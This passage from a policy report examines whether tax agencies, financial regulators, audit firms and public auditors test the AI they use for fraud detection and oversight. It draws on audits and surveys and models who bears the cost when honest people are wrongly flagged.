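Completing an ethics assessment and measuring how often a model flags honest taxpayers are separate tasks, and the ATO could do either without the other. The Australian auditors examined how the ATO governs its models more than how well they perform. Caralee McLiesh, Australia's Auditor-General, wrote that her office would keep its focus on governance while it developed the ability to do more technical audits. The audit office's findings show that the ATO would have struggled to prove its models were fair, but they don't show that the models were unfair.

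The audited agencies may not be typical, because auditors do not pick them at random. The Australian National Audit Office started with the ATO because it uses technology extensively, and two members of Congress asked GAO to look at the IRS. Heavy users of technology may look worse than a typical agency because they have more systems to lose track of, or better because they tend to have more specialists. The ATO described itself to the auditors as a leading agency in data governance. The Dutch survey largely avoided this selection problem by asking 70 organizations, but it had to rely on their answers.

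Both tax agencies were using AI before they had completed assessments that their own or their government's rules required. This finding is narrower than the headline percentages suggest. The audits do not establish how many of those systems worked badly, or how common the problem is in unaudited agencies.

### Enforcement AI compared with other AI

None of these audits compares how thoroughly an agency examines its enforcement AI and its other AI. The Dutch summary classifies about two-thirds of the systems as supporting internal processes with no direct effect on citizens or businesses, but it does not give the purposes of the systems whose risks had not been weighed. GAO sorted the IRS's use cases by purpose but did not break down the 62 faulty entries that way. TIGTA's five cases were high-impact systems, a category that is not limited to enforcement.

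The Australian audit comes closest to a comparison. As of July 2024, the ATO had a more formal risk check for publicly available generative AI tools, such as a chatbot that helps staff write emails, than for the models that select taxpayers for compliance action. An employee who wants to use a public tool for work has to assess its benefits and risks and find a senior sponsor. One group of officials then reviews the application and another approves or rejects it. The ATO had no defined process for assessing the risk level of its other AI, including the models that select taxpayers.

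The difference may reflect lighter scrutiny of enforcement AI, but there are other possible explanations. Public tools carry a security risk because staff might paste taxpayers' information into them. They were also new, whereas the ATO already governed its own models under its existing data rules. Nearly all of those models dealt with taxpayers' compliance or with tax agents, so there was no group of in-house models for other purposes to compare them with. The difference may therefore depend on whether the AI was bought or built in-house. The ATO's process for public tools also had gaps. A risk assessment of generative AI that it began in September 2023 was still unfinished in July 2024.

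If anything, the evidence from the IRS points the other way. The agency tested at least some of its audit models before using them, and held one back after a pilot. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports TIGTA's finding that the IRS collects unreliable data on its chatbots, which do not decide whom to audit. This limits the agency's ability to tell whether they work effectively. The voice bots and chatbots are widely used, with nearly 25 million taxpayer sessions in the 2025 filing season.

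The systems missing from the inventories tend to be used for enforcement. The IRS left out its criminal investigators' tools, and the ATO left out software it used to extract intelligence. But GAO had looked for omissions in the criminal investigation unit, so it was more likely to find some there than in a unit it did not ask.

On this evidence, government AI in general is poorly examined, but whether using it for enforcement makes the problem worse remains unclear. The IRS could largely answer that from its own records. Its inventory already lists the purpose of each use case. Adding dates for testing, first use and independent review would show whether the agency takes longer to examine fraud models than chatbots.

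## Regulators and auditors as users and examiners of AI

Auditors can ask for a tax agency's records to see how it checks its AI, but few people have looked at regulators and auditors that closely. Most of the evidence about them comes from surveys in which they describe their own work, some of them from companies that sell AI software or advice. The main exception is the British audit firms, whose regulator read their policies and looked at some of their tools.

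Most of the surveys ask either about an overseer's own tools or about the AI in the organizations it oversees, but not both.

### How far financial regulators have adopted AI

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators between October 2025 and January 2026, as well as 352 financial firms. Participation was voluntary and nobody verified the answers. Regulators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the results may overstate how much a typical regulator uses it.

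Even so, 62 of the 130 regulators, or 48 percent, were only exploring AI or barely using it. The other 68 had at least reached the pilot stage, but 43 of them had gone no further. By comparison, 81 percent of financial firms had at least reached the pilot stage. Only 8 of the 79 regulators in emerging and developing economies had moved past pilots, compared with 17 of the 51 in advanced economies.

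Regulators most often used AI to watch markets for misconduct. Of the 74 regulators for which this was relevant, 7 had fully deployed AI for it and 16 had a tool in development or on trial. No more than about 10 percent of regulators had fully deployed AI for any of the 28 possible uses the researchers asked about.

Supervisors' use of generative AI, which produces text and other content, was similarly limited a year earlier. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports a survey by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. Of the 42 authorities that replied in early 2025, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it, mostly to draft, summarize and translate documents. Only one authority had a tool that its staff needed to complete a supervisory process. All 42 belonged to a network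 for sharing experience of supervisory technology, so other authorities may well have been doing less.

Some of the tools under development would do more than draft text. One authority was building a system to read the minutes of banks' board meetings, measure how much each director dominated the discussion and assess the bank's reputational risk. Another had developed a tool that reads audit reports on payment companies and sorts the companies by how well they comply with the rules. It helps supervisors decide which ones to inspect or take enforcement action against. If it misreads a report, supervisors may overlook a company that is breaking the rules.

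Adoption appears to have sped up since then. *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*, an annual comparison by the trade publication Central Banking, reports that about three-quarters of supervisors use AI, up from a quarter the year before. The 2026 figure comes from only 35 institutions. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, also from Central Banking, reports that nine of them, or 25.7 percent, use no AI. With a sample this small, part of the rise could be due to a change in who replied. But Prenio's figure of 12 authorities out of 42, or 29 percent, supports the low starting point.

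The 35 supervisors still most commonly use AI to summarize and prepare documents, although nearly half also use it to analyze data. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, about 40 percent of 48 central banks reported using no AI in their risk departments, which are separate from bank supervision.

Regulators are also behind firms in adopting agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal largely on its own. In the Cambridge survey, 28 percent of regulators were at least piloting it, compared with 52 percent of firms. S&P Global found only a handful of supervisors testing it, on low-risk tasks.

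All this counts against the idea that overseers rush to adopt AI.

### What regulators know about the industry's AI

The Cambridge survey is the best available evidence on whether overseers use AI without examining it in the organizations they oversee. Only 24 percent of regulators collected data on how widely the financial industry was adopting AI. Another 34 percent planned to start within two years, and 43 percent had no such plan.

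Fewer regulators collected data on the risks. About 16 percent collected data on the quality of firms' models, data and governance. Half of the regulators named algorithmic bias among the five biggest risks of AI in finance, but only 6 of 114 (5 percent) collected data on bias or discrimination, and 67 had no plans to. Regulators could not rely on firms for this data either, because 65 percent of firms said they did not monitor their models for bias.

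The Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the global financial system, also found in 2026 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The board urged them to adopt formal measures and fill gaps in their data, particularly on model risks, data governance and the possibility that AI will cause markets to move together.

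At least about 29 regulators were piloting AI or further along but were not collecting data on how firms used it. This minimum is calculated from published figures that do not report the overlap directly. Sixty-eight regulators were at least piloting AI, 28 collected data on firms' adoption, and about 11 did not answer the question about data collection. Even if every regulator in the last two groups was also among the 68, about 29 would remain.

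The size of the gap depends on what counts as using AI and what counts as overseeing it. The gap looks large when the 52 percent of regulators that had at least a pilot are compared with the 24 percent that collected adoption data. But collecting data from an entire industry takes much more work than running a pilot, which one team can do. If only regulators that have moved past pilots count as users, 19 percent use AI and the gap disappears. It returns if overseeing AI means collecting data on bias.

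A regulator can also examine AI without industry-wide data. A banking supervisor might use its long-standing powers to ask one bank how it tested its lending model, and the Cambridge report notes that many authorities have begun by applying their existing rules to AI. Those examinations would not show up in the 24 percent. However, without the wider data, a regulator will find it harder to decide which banks to examine first, or to notice that many of them (and perhaps the regulator too) depend on the same few suppliers.

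It is hard to tell from firms' own answers how closely anyone examines them. When asked which rules applied to their AI, 65 percent of the 333 firms chose both AI-specific and financial rules, while 58 percent said they were not currently subject to any requirements on AI. At least 76 firms must have chosen both of these answers. Firms that operate in several countries could have had good reason to, but some were probably confused.

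Regulators' use of AI could easily grow faster than their knowledge of how the industry uses it. If every regulator that plans to collect data on AI adoption starts on time, 57 percent of regulators will be collecting it by early 2028. About three-quarters of the supervisors in Central Banking's smaller sample already use AI.

### How regulators see their own AI

The Cambridge researchers asked regulators whether AI would help or hinder their objectives, first when the industry used it and then when they used it themselves. These are some of the results:

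| Objective | Own AI a challenge | Industry AI a challenge | Own AI supportive | Industry AI supportive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Consumer protection | 5% | 27% | 60% | 27% |
| Technology and cyber resilience | 14% | 27% | 47% | 19% |
| Market conduct | 7% | 19% | 58% | 25% |
| Fighting financial crime | 10% | 18% | 60% | 42% |
| Financial stability | 5% | 13% | 52% | 22% |

Regulators were less worried about their own AI than about the industry's in all fourteen areas the researchers asked about. The difference was largest for consumer protection, where 4 of 80 regulators saw their own AI as a challenge and 22 of 81 saw the industry's AI as one.

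Some of this difference is reasonable. A bank's AI can wrongly refuse someone a loan, whereas a regulator's AI is more likely to summarize documents. Regulators can also decide how to use their own tools, and many haven't used them enough to run into problems.

But a quarter of regulators were piloting or using AI to supervise how firms treat consumers. If one of these tools missed a lender that was misleading its customers, the customers would suffer and the regulator might never find out, just as a benefits agency does not learn about the fraud its model misses. Regulators also had little evidence to justify their confidence. Sixty-three percent said it was difficult to measure the value of the AI they had deployed.

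These answers are opinions and only indirect evidence of whether regulators examine their own tools. Some signs suggest that regulators are starting to do so. In a contribution to the Cambridge report, World Bank staff wrote that authorities in emerging and developing economies were increasingly adopting formal policies on their own use of AI. Most of those without a policy or strategy expected to have one by mid-2026.

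### How audit firms check their tools

The best evidence on whether overseers examine their own tools is the FRC's review of six British audit firms. Besides the lack of formal monitoring of audit quality, the review found that firms had begun using machine learning to scan all of a company's accounting entries or sales and pick out the unusual ones. The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the additional risks of AI.

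The firms' existing tests might miss questions about an AI tool, such as what data the developers used to train the model, whether auditors can explain its results, and whether those results are biased. The firms planned to add checks for AI, and the FRC encouraged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using the tools. The firms had therefore adopted AI before they had a process designed to examine it, although they had tested the tools in other ways.

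The review also found weaknesses in how firms handled automated tools in general:

- Most firms used the same certification process for every centrally certified tool, whatever its risk.
- Some let tools skip central certification if only a small number of audit teams used them, and left those teams to do the checking.
- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. Others said they explained them in training or guidance.
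- Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, although one required it at least every three years.

The last of these is a particular problem for AI, because a model can drift while its code stays the same. A firm that waits for a software update before retesting the model could miss the drift.

Emily Jefferis, head of audit quality at KPMG UK, responded to the FRC's criticism in Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*, calling AI's effect on quality "a subjective matter". She said KPMG tracked the adoption of all its tools and was close to its target of having every auditor use AI on every audit. The article also suggested that one unnamed firm had a performance indicator for the tools' contribution to quality, but the FRC described it as a target for how much auditors used certain tools.

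Jefferis has a point, since nobody knows how many errors an audit missed. But KPMG's adoption figures don't show whether its tools work. A firm could plant known errors in a set of test accounts and see how many the tool finds, or record how many of the entries it flags lead to a correction. It could also compare inspection results for audits that did and did not use a tool. That comparison would need to account for risk, because firms sometimes try new tools on lower-risk audits.

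The FRC went further in March 2026, when its announcement *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* introduced guidance on generative and agentic AI. The regulator described this guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator in the world. It suggests ways for firms to gain confidence in a tool's output, with examples such as summarizing board minutes and reviewing contracts. Firms use their professional judgment to decide how much checking to do, and human auditors remain accountable for the audit.

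The FRC said it was not responding to any deficiencies it had found, and that it expected agentic AI to come after the tools firms were already adopting. So for agentic AI, at least, the guidance may have arrived before most firms started using it. But the guidance doesn't prove that firms do the checks, and the FRC's earlier guidance, from June 2025, added no new requirements. Another review would be needed to find out whether firms now measure how their tools affect audit quality.

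The FRC's work therefore supports the claim for the audit firms, which had not fully examined their own AI, but contradicts it for their regulator, which did look at the firms' AI and found the problem.

The FRC also uses AI itself, having converted its review from a PDF to a web page with an AI tool. A notice at the top of the page warns that no human has verified the result. This matters very little, because the conversion plays no part in overseeing anyone and the original is available, so an overseer can reasonably leave some of its AI unchecked.

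### Public audit offices

Heyaca and Pallotta's study for the OECD found that public audit offices were at an early stage of AI adoption, but one of its figures seems inconsistent with that finding. Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* reports that 13 of the 15 institutions (87 percent) had at least one AI tool in production.

Both can be true because an office needs only one working tool to be among the 13, and many of the offices' tools were small or still on trial. Some tools look for anomalies in procurement and financial records or predict which organizations are likely to break the rules, while others draft and translate documents. An office whose only working tool translates documents would count towards the 87 percent even though it doesn't use AI for oversight.

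About as many offices had written rules for AI as had working tools. Twelve of the 15 had internal guidelines or policies on AI, ten had a formal strategy and 13 offered staff training. Between one and three offices therefore had a tool in production without guidelines. The offices did better on this than the Australian government bodies described earlier, but having guidelines does not mean an office has tested its tools.

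These figures cover only the offices' own AI tools and do not show whether the same offices audit the AI that governments use. Many audit offices do, including the twelve in EUROSAI's joint audit. If most audit offices' own tools are still pilots, some may have audited their governments' AI before they relied on AI themselves.

### Internal auditors

A poll by the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) suggests that internal auditors have adopted AI faster than financial regulators. Gartner polled 161 heads of internal audit through a webinar in May 2026, and 93 percent reported some use of AI. But only 15 percent had defined, organized uses for it, and about half said individual staff used tools as they saw fit.

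In a larger webinar poll of 743 audit professionals by Gartner (2026), 60 percent used generative AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports. Only 30 percent used it for audit testing, the work closest to oversight with AI as defined here. The results could be skewed towards people who are embracing AI, according to *Audit Leaders Currently in the "Throw AI at the Wall"*, an article on the accounting news site Going Concern.

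Most internal audit leaders are not confident that their teams can audit AI. In Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026), 83 percent of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for 2026, but only 34 percent were confident that they could address it. AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025), based on a survey of 213 audit leaders, found that 28 percent were confident in their teams' ability to audit AI risks.

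The 93 percent figure describes what auditors do, while the 34 and 28 percent figures describe how they feel, so the difference between them does not measure the oversight gap. An auditor can use a chatbot to tidy up a report without feeling ready to audit a lending model, and a confident team may never have audited one. A count of departments that had completed an audit of an AI system would be much more useful, but the published headline figures do not include one.

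The organizations behind these surveys also stand to gain if auditors think they are falling behind, though this does not make the figures wrong. Gartner sells advice on the subject. AuditBoard, now called Optro, sells audit software that uses AI, and its announcement recommended AI as a way for auditors to cope with limited resources.

AuditBoard also worked with the Internal Audit Foundation, the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body. For *Internal Audit and AI-Enabled Fraud*, they surveyed 373 North American audit leaders in late 2025. Eighty-three percent planned to use more AI over the next year, while 62 percent said their teams were unprepared or only minimally prepared to detect AI-enabled fraud. *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (Internal Audit Foundation, 2026) names AuditBoard as the sponsor of the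 foundation's annual survey.

The foundation uses "AI-enabled fraud" to mean crimes such as using AI to forge invoices or imitate someone's voice. A team could be good at catching forged invoices without ever having examined its own company's AI, so the 62 percent figure is not evidence of any oversight gap.

In 2026, ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related fields about their organizations as a whole. Ninety percent believed that employees in their organization used AI, and 38 percent said the organization had a formal, comprehensive policy on it, up from 28 percent the year before. A quarter of organizations still had no active policy. These results concern organizations that use AI without examining it, but they mostly cover everyday use by staff rather than the use of AI to catch fraud or misconduct.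 ISACA sells a credential in AI auditing, so it too has something to gain from the results.

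## Who gains from detection and who bears its errors

When an AI system catches a fraud, the agency using it can claim the money saved. When the system flags an honest person, that person bears most of the harm, which rarely appears in the agency's figures. An agency can therefore have a strong reason to adopt AI for oversight but only a weak reason to examine it, even if its staff want to treat people fairly. These incentives can be modeled as two simple decisions, although at least one agency has not behaved as the model predicts.

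### Two decisions

An agency that considers only its own books will deploy a system if:

recoveries it can claim > cost of building and running the system

The balance for the public has one more term:

public balance = recoveries − costs − harm to people wrongly flagged

The invented model described earlier flagged 16,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones. If each correct flag saves £1,000 and the system costs £5 million, including the staff who review its flags, the agency records a gain of £11 million. If each wrong flag does £300 of harm through lost time, delayed payments and worry, the harm comes to £14.7 million, so the public loses £3.7 million overall.

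Fairly small changes reverse this result. The public breaks even if a wrong flag does £224 of harm instead of £300, if a correct flag saves about £1,230, or if the system deters 3,700 people from attempting a £1,000 fraud. But if the agency would have caught a quarter of the 16,000 frauds with its old methods, the system adds only £12 million in recoveries and the public's loss grows to £7.7 million. The agency could still claim a gain of £11 million.

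All these calculations assume that the agency would check no one without the system. If it would otherwise interview every claimant, the system spares most honest people an interview, and that benefit should be counted among the public's gains and losses.

The agency and the public can also disagree about how to set the system. Under the higher threshold described earlier, the model catches fewer frauds but flags far fewer honest people:

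| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Agency's gain | Public balance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 16,000 | 49,000 | £11.0m | −£3.7m |
| Higher | 12,000 | 19,600 | £7.0m | £1.1m |

The higher threshold leaves the public £4.8 million better off and the agency £4 million worse off. Fewer flags would also mean less reviewing, but even if the whole £5 million were reviewing costs and fell in proportion to the number of flags, the agency would record £9.6 million, still less than before.

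The second decision is whether to examine the system. An agency will do so if:

value to it of fixing faults > cost of looking + expected cost of disclosure

The expected damage from disclosure is the probability that the results become public multiplied by the damage they would do. The cost of checking includes the recoveries the agency gives up. The random check described earlier, for example, would find about 1,200 fewer frauds, so the agency would recover £1.2 million less.

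Suppose an examination costing £2 million would show the agency how to avoid wrongly flagging 10,000 honest claimants without missing any more fraud. That would prevent £3 million of harm, so the examination is worth paying for. But the agency would save at most £77 in reviewing costs per claimant, or £770,000 in total, so it would lose money on the examination even if the results stayed secret. If the same examination instead uncovered an extra £3 million of fraud, the agency would gain. Agencies are therefore likely to look for missed fraud more readily than for wrong flags.

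The IRS is an exception. Under the first formula, it would have deployed its pilot model for selecting tax returns, which was expected to bring in more tax per hour of audit work. It held the model back because using it would have meant auditing more compliant taxpayers.

Disclosure can also help an agency. DWP defends its advances model by citing its own finding that the model is about three times better than random selection. An agency has a reason to test its system and publish the results when it expects them to be good, and has the least reason to test when it suspects a fault.

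### How agencies count what they save

The US Treasury first credited AI with recovering money in fiscal year 2023. *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* reported that the department had recovered over $375 million by using AI to detect check fraud in near real time. For fiscal year 2024, the Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, partly thanks to AI.

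Nextgov/FCW's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) reports that the Treasury attributed $1 billion of the total to machine learning on checks, $2.5 billion to identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions, $500 million to risk-based screening and $180 million to more efficient payment scheduling. Machine learning may have contributed to the second and third amounts, but a spokesperson said the department could not give more detail because of the nature of the schemes. The total also includes payments made in error, some of them the government's own mistakes.

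In *Statement of Renata Miskell*, Miskell (2026) told Congress on the Treasury's behalf that AI had helped it stop or recover more than $1.9 billion in check fraud over fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If $1 billion of that came in 2024, about $900 million came in 2025, so the part the Treasury ties most clearly to machine learning did not grow, although the overall total it claimed did. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most federal payments for the Treasury, put the total it prevented or recovered in 2024 at $7.5 billion. That is well above the figure announced at the time, though the two figures may cover different things. The bureau's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* gives a total of $11.5 billion for 2025.

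The Treasury probably recovered a lot of money with machine learning. But it was recovering money from banks for bad checks before it used AI, and the first formula should count only what AI added.

According to the National Audit Office, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates its savings by adding the past overpayments it finds, less the money it will not recover, to an estimate of the future overpayments it has prevented. That estimate depends on how long DWP assumes each overpayment would otherwise have lasted. In 2023–24, DWP changed this and other assumptions, which made each overpayment it found from 2024–25 onwards count for more. Its estimated savings rose from £1.35 billion to £2.0 billion between those two years, and the new assumptions may explain some of the increase.

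DWP can also count a claim as a saving if the person closed it after a check began and DWP suspects the check was why. Some of these people were presumably committing fraud. But an honest person might give up a claim because the evidence was too hard to gather, and DWP could then record that person's loss as a saving.

DWP claims only modest savings from the advances model alone. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a letter from the department saying that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The £4.4 million estimate works out to about £630 per rejection, slightly more than the average advance of about £570, so DWP appears to have counted roughly the full value of each rejected advance as saved.

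DWP does not know what the model cost because it cannot separate the model's costs from its other spending on data analytics. Its dedicated funding for data and analytics was £73 million over the same three years, and a small part of that would be enough to exceed the model's direct savings. DWP says its wider improvements to controls prevented much more fraud indirectly, but some of the apparent fall in advances fraud came before May 2022, when the National Audit Office says the model went into use.

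### Targets and orders to move quickly

Savings matter more to an agency when it has already promised them. The UK government has earmarked £6.7 billion for the Department for Work and Pensions' work on fraud and error between 2020–21 and 2028–29, because it expected the work to reduce benefit spending. The Office for Budget Responsibility has already included the expected savings in its official forecasts of the public finances. Pausing a large anti-fraud program to examine it could therefore leave a shortfall in the government's budget.

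The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) beat its savings targets in 2023–24 and 2024–25. Ministers want £9.6 billion of savings by 2030, according to the department's *DWP annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025*. DWP has also set a new ambition to cut overpayments to 2.8 percent of welfare spending by 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Neither goal requires DWP to reduce the number of honest people it investigates.

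In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Treasury to ensure that payments it makes for other agencies "undergo pre-certification verification", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*. The order covers payment checks in general, many of which match names and account numbers rather than use AI. In fiscal year 2024, only 4 percent of federal programs had completed the legal steps to use every database in Do Not Pay, the Treasury's system for checking payments. Miskell said the Treasury expects all federal programs to have full use of it by the end of fiscal year 2026.

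The Bureau of the Fiscal Service set a target of deploying 15 "high value analytics use cases" in fiscal year 2025 and deployed 92. It has since dropped this measure but still has targets for how many potentially improper payments it identifies, prevents and recovers. The target for identifying them rose from 75,000 in 2025 to nearly two million in 2026. None of the bureau's published performance measures counts payments it wrongly stopped.

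### What a wrong flag costs

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with government into three kinds. People have to learn what the government requires, spend time and money complying, and cope with stress and stigma. A fraud flag can impose all three on someone who has already complied once.

DWP's mostly rule-based Targeted Case Review gives an idea of the work involved. Claimants have two weeks to supply evidence and may then have to answer questions by telephone. If they miss the deadline, DWP can suspend their payments. Most reviewed claims turn out to be correct. Some reviews find that DWP has underpaid the claimant, so even a person who did nothing wrong may gain from one.

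The burden of the advances model is probably lighter, since the typical delay is a day, but even a light burden can matter when there are many wrong flags. If between 6 and 22 percent of the model's flags were correct, as the earlier rough estimates suggested, it produced between 25,000 and 110,000 wrong flags alongside its 7,000 correct ones. Average harm of between £40 and £175 per wrong flag would cancel out the £4.4 million saved, before counting the model's costs. A day's delay might be a serious problem for someone who has run out of food, though only a minor nuisance to someone with savings.

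A different baseline could also easily reverse this result. Compared with the old system of an appointment for every applicant, sparing 1.4 million people a year just £1 of trouble each would be worth about £4.2 million over three years, nearly as much as the fraud the model directly stopped.

Agencies can count some of these errors. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) added about 5.6 million records to its file of deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, were wrong (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2026). Other agencies match payments against this file, so a living person listed as dead can lose those payments. Although the file is ordinary record-keeping rather than AI, it has a known error rate, which most fraud models lack.

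It also shows that the public can gain much more than it loses. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports a Treasury estimate that one year of matching payments against the full death file, through Do Not Pay, saved $113.5 million and cost $4.6 million. The cost figure covers the Treasury's own expenses, such as staff, technology and fees to the SSA, but not harm to people wrongly listed as dead. Even if all 12,504 errors had led to a stopped payment, the harm would have to average about $8,700 per error to cancel the net saving of $109 million. This comparison uses savings from 2024 and errors from 2025, but the margin is large enough to suggest that the program was worthwhile.

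Systems such as Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system are at the other extreme. They wrongly accused people of owing money and did far more than £300 of harm to many of them.

### Three theories of why organizations do not look

The two formulas treat an agency as a single person making a calculation. Three older theories, none of them about AI, explain in more detail what officials respond to.

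In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that much of how governments organize themselves comes from officials' efforts to avoid blame. To blame someone, people must believe that a harm was avoidable and that somebody was responsible for it. People tend to notice failures more than successes, so an official may prefer avoiding blame to earning credit. Hood described officials who avoid blame by arguing their case or keeping quiet, by handing responsibility to others, or by following set procedures so that they make fewer decisions of their own.

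If this theory is right, an agency will examine its AI when it would be blamed for not knowing about a fault, and avoid looking when only a bad result would attract attention. DWP's reluctance to publish its fairness analyses fits this reasonably well. So does its emphasis on having a person make the final decision, which is a real safeguard but also spreads responsibility if something goes wrong. However, DWP's stated reason for secrecy, that details would help fraudsters, may be sincere.

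Blame can also explain why DWP works so hard on detection. The UK's public auditors have declined to give its accounts a clean opinion for 38 years running because of fraud and error. No comparable annual verdict covers the people it wrongly suspects. The National Audit Office has also disputed for years how DWP labels some overpayments. DWP can treat a claimant's failure to declare income from other benefits as the claimant's error, even though its own records show what the claimant receives.

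The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed a different mechanism in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt policies and structures that society regards as proper because this brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves their work. Following those policies strictly can interfere with daily work, so organizations keep their daily work separate from the policies, a practice now known as decoupling. Organizations also avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference between policy and practice.

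If this is right, AI policies should spread faster than the checks they require, and the gap should persist. The ATO's unfinished ethics assessments fit this prediction, but the agency could also just be catching up. Repeating the Australian counts after a few years would help show which explanation is correct.

Decoupling could also apply to the adoption of AI. An agency may deploy AI partly because people expect a modern agency to have it, and a target for the number of analytics uses would reward the agency for doing so.

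In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life, often without good evidence that it worked. Auditors who cannot check the work directly tend to check the organization's systems for controlling it. The organization then produces the records auditors want, and everyone feels reassured. Power warned that audits could become a ritual with little connection to the work, or could distort the work as staff concentrated on what auditors measure.

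Power's theory therefore predicts that agencies will complete more risk assessments each year and still not know how many honest people their systems flag. The Australian audit's focus on governance shows how this could happen. However, TIGTA's auditors did ask about results when they examined the IRS's models.

The theories suggest different remedies. If officials mainly fear blame, they might test more if they were protected when they reported faults early. Under Meyer and Rowan's account, a new policy would change little unless somebody inspected the work. Power would expect even inspections to achieve little if inspectors read documents instead of testing outcomes.

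### Whether agencies evaluate anything else

A simpler explanation is that agencies may underinvest in evaluating everything they do, including their use of AI. Evaluation takes skilled staff and produces nothing the public can see, so it is easy to postpone.

DWP later admitted that its 2018 strategy on fraud, error and debt set out principles rather than deliverables, and it never produced the delivery plan it had intended to write. It approved a new strategy in November 2024, and about a year later was still in the early stages of working out how to evaluate it. It was also only beginning to assess whether its fraud controls, most of which do not use AI, were cost-effective, although its auditors had recommended this in 2023.

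US agencies have similar problems. Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* that agencies lacked a robust understanding of how much they lost to fraud until GAO published its estimates, the first in 2023. GAO now estimates that they lose $233 billion to $521 billion a year. Global Government Forum reports that agencies still do not estimate improper payments for some programs they consider at risk of making significant ones. The Department of Energy screened $12.45 billion of payments through Do Not Pay in fiscal year 2025, but says it cannot easily determine how much this prevented in improper payments.

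DWP's advances model may have received more scrutiny than many of the department's other controls. In July, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent Parliament an assessment of the model's effectiveness, in addition to the published fairness assessment.

But underinvestment cannot be the whole explanation, because DWP measures some things thoroughly. In 2025–26, it used statistical sampling to estimate fraud and error in benefits that made up 91 percent of its benefit spending. It also estimates how much it underpays claimants, including £3.7 billion they missed in 2025–26 because of their own mistakes, so it does not measure only its own losses. An agency able to do this could probably estimate how many honest claimants its systems flag.

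Comparing how agencies test AI and older tools would not be enough to show whether poor testing comes from neglect or from incentives. An agency has the same incentive to ignore wrong flags from a neural network as from a rule written in 1995, so either explanation could produce equally poor testing of both. Comparing what agencies test for would reveal more. If they simply neglect evaluation, they should know as little about the money their systems recover as about the honest people they flag. If incentives are the main cause, they should know much more about the money. DWP's published savings and the Treasury's performance measures point towards incentives, but this evidence covers only two agencies.

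A better test would change one thing at a time. One group of agencies could receive evaluation money to spend as they choose, and another could be required to pay compensation for each wrong flag. If the problem is a lack of resources, the first group should start counting its wrong flags. If the problem is incentives, the first group would probably spend the money on finding more fraud, while the second would start counting its wrong flags.

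## Staff, records and access, and whether using AI builds them

An agency may want to examine its AI but be unable to. Somebody has to know that a system exists, obtain its documents and data, have people who can test it, and have the authority to stop it. Failure at one step usually blocks the rest. Auditors cannot request the records of a system they have never heard of, and testers can do little without data. If nobody has tested a system, the official with the authority to stop it has no good reason to do so. Testing also won't remove a serious fault if nobody has that authority.

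The IRS has missed some of its contractors' AI, kept few testing records and lost specialist staff. The main weakness of its outside watchdogs, GAO and the inspectors general, is that they can recommend that an agency stop using a model but cannot order it to.

Small failures also compound. Suppose an agency has listed 90 percent of its AI systems, has usable records for 60 percent, has enough testers for 30 percent and has the authority to stop 90 percent. If these shortfalls are unrelated, it can fully examine 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 15 percent, of its systems. A perfect inventory would raise that only to 16 percent, while doubling the number of testers would raise it to 29 percent. Managers would probably send the testers to systems with good records, which could bring the share closer to 30 percent, the most the agency could examine without more testers.

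Buying an AI tool requires none of the four. A fraud unit needs money, data and usually a security approval, and the supplier can provide the model and the people to install it. The unit can do this alone, but an examination often requires several offices to cooperate.

### The Pentagon's vacant posts

In October 2026, GAO reported on how the US Department of Defense (DOD) oversees its AI. Most military AI does not oversee anyone in the sense used here, although some comes close. The Maven system, for example, scans imagery and video and flags unusual activity for analysts. The review is therefore better evidence of how well a large organization can examine AI in general than of how it treats AI used for oversight.

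DOD calls its approach Responsible AI. It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and published a plan with 64 lines of effort, or tasks, in 2022. Part of the aim was to speed up adoption, because DOD reasoned that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance and policy, and the military services and defense agencies are supposed to carry them out.

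DOD had 378 reported AI use cases in February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO noted in a review of generative AI that DOD is exempt from the inventory requirement that applies to other US agencies.

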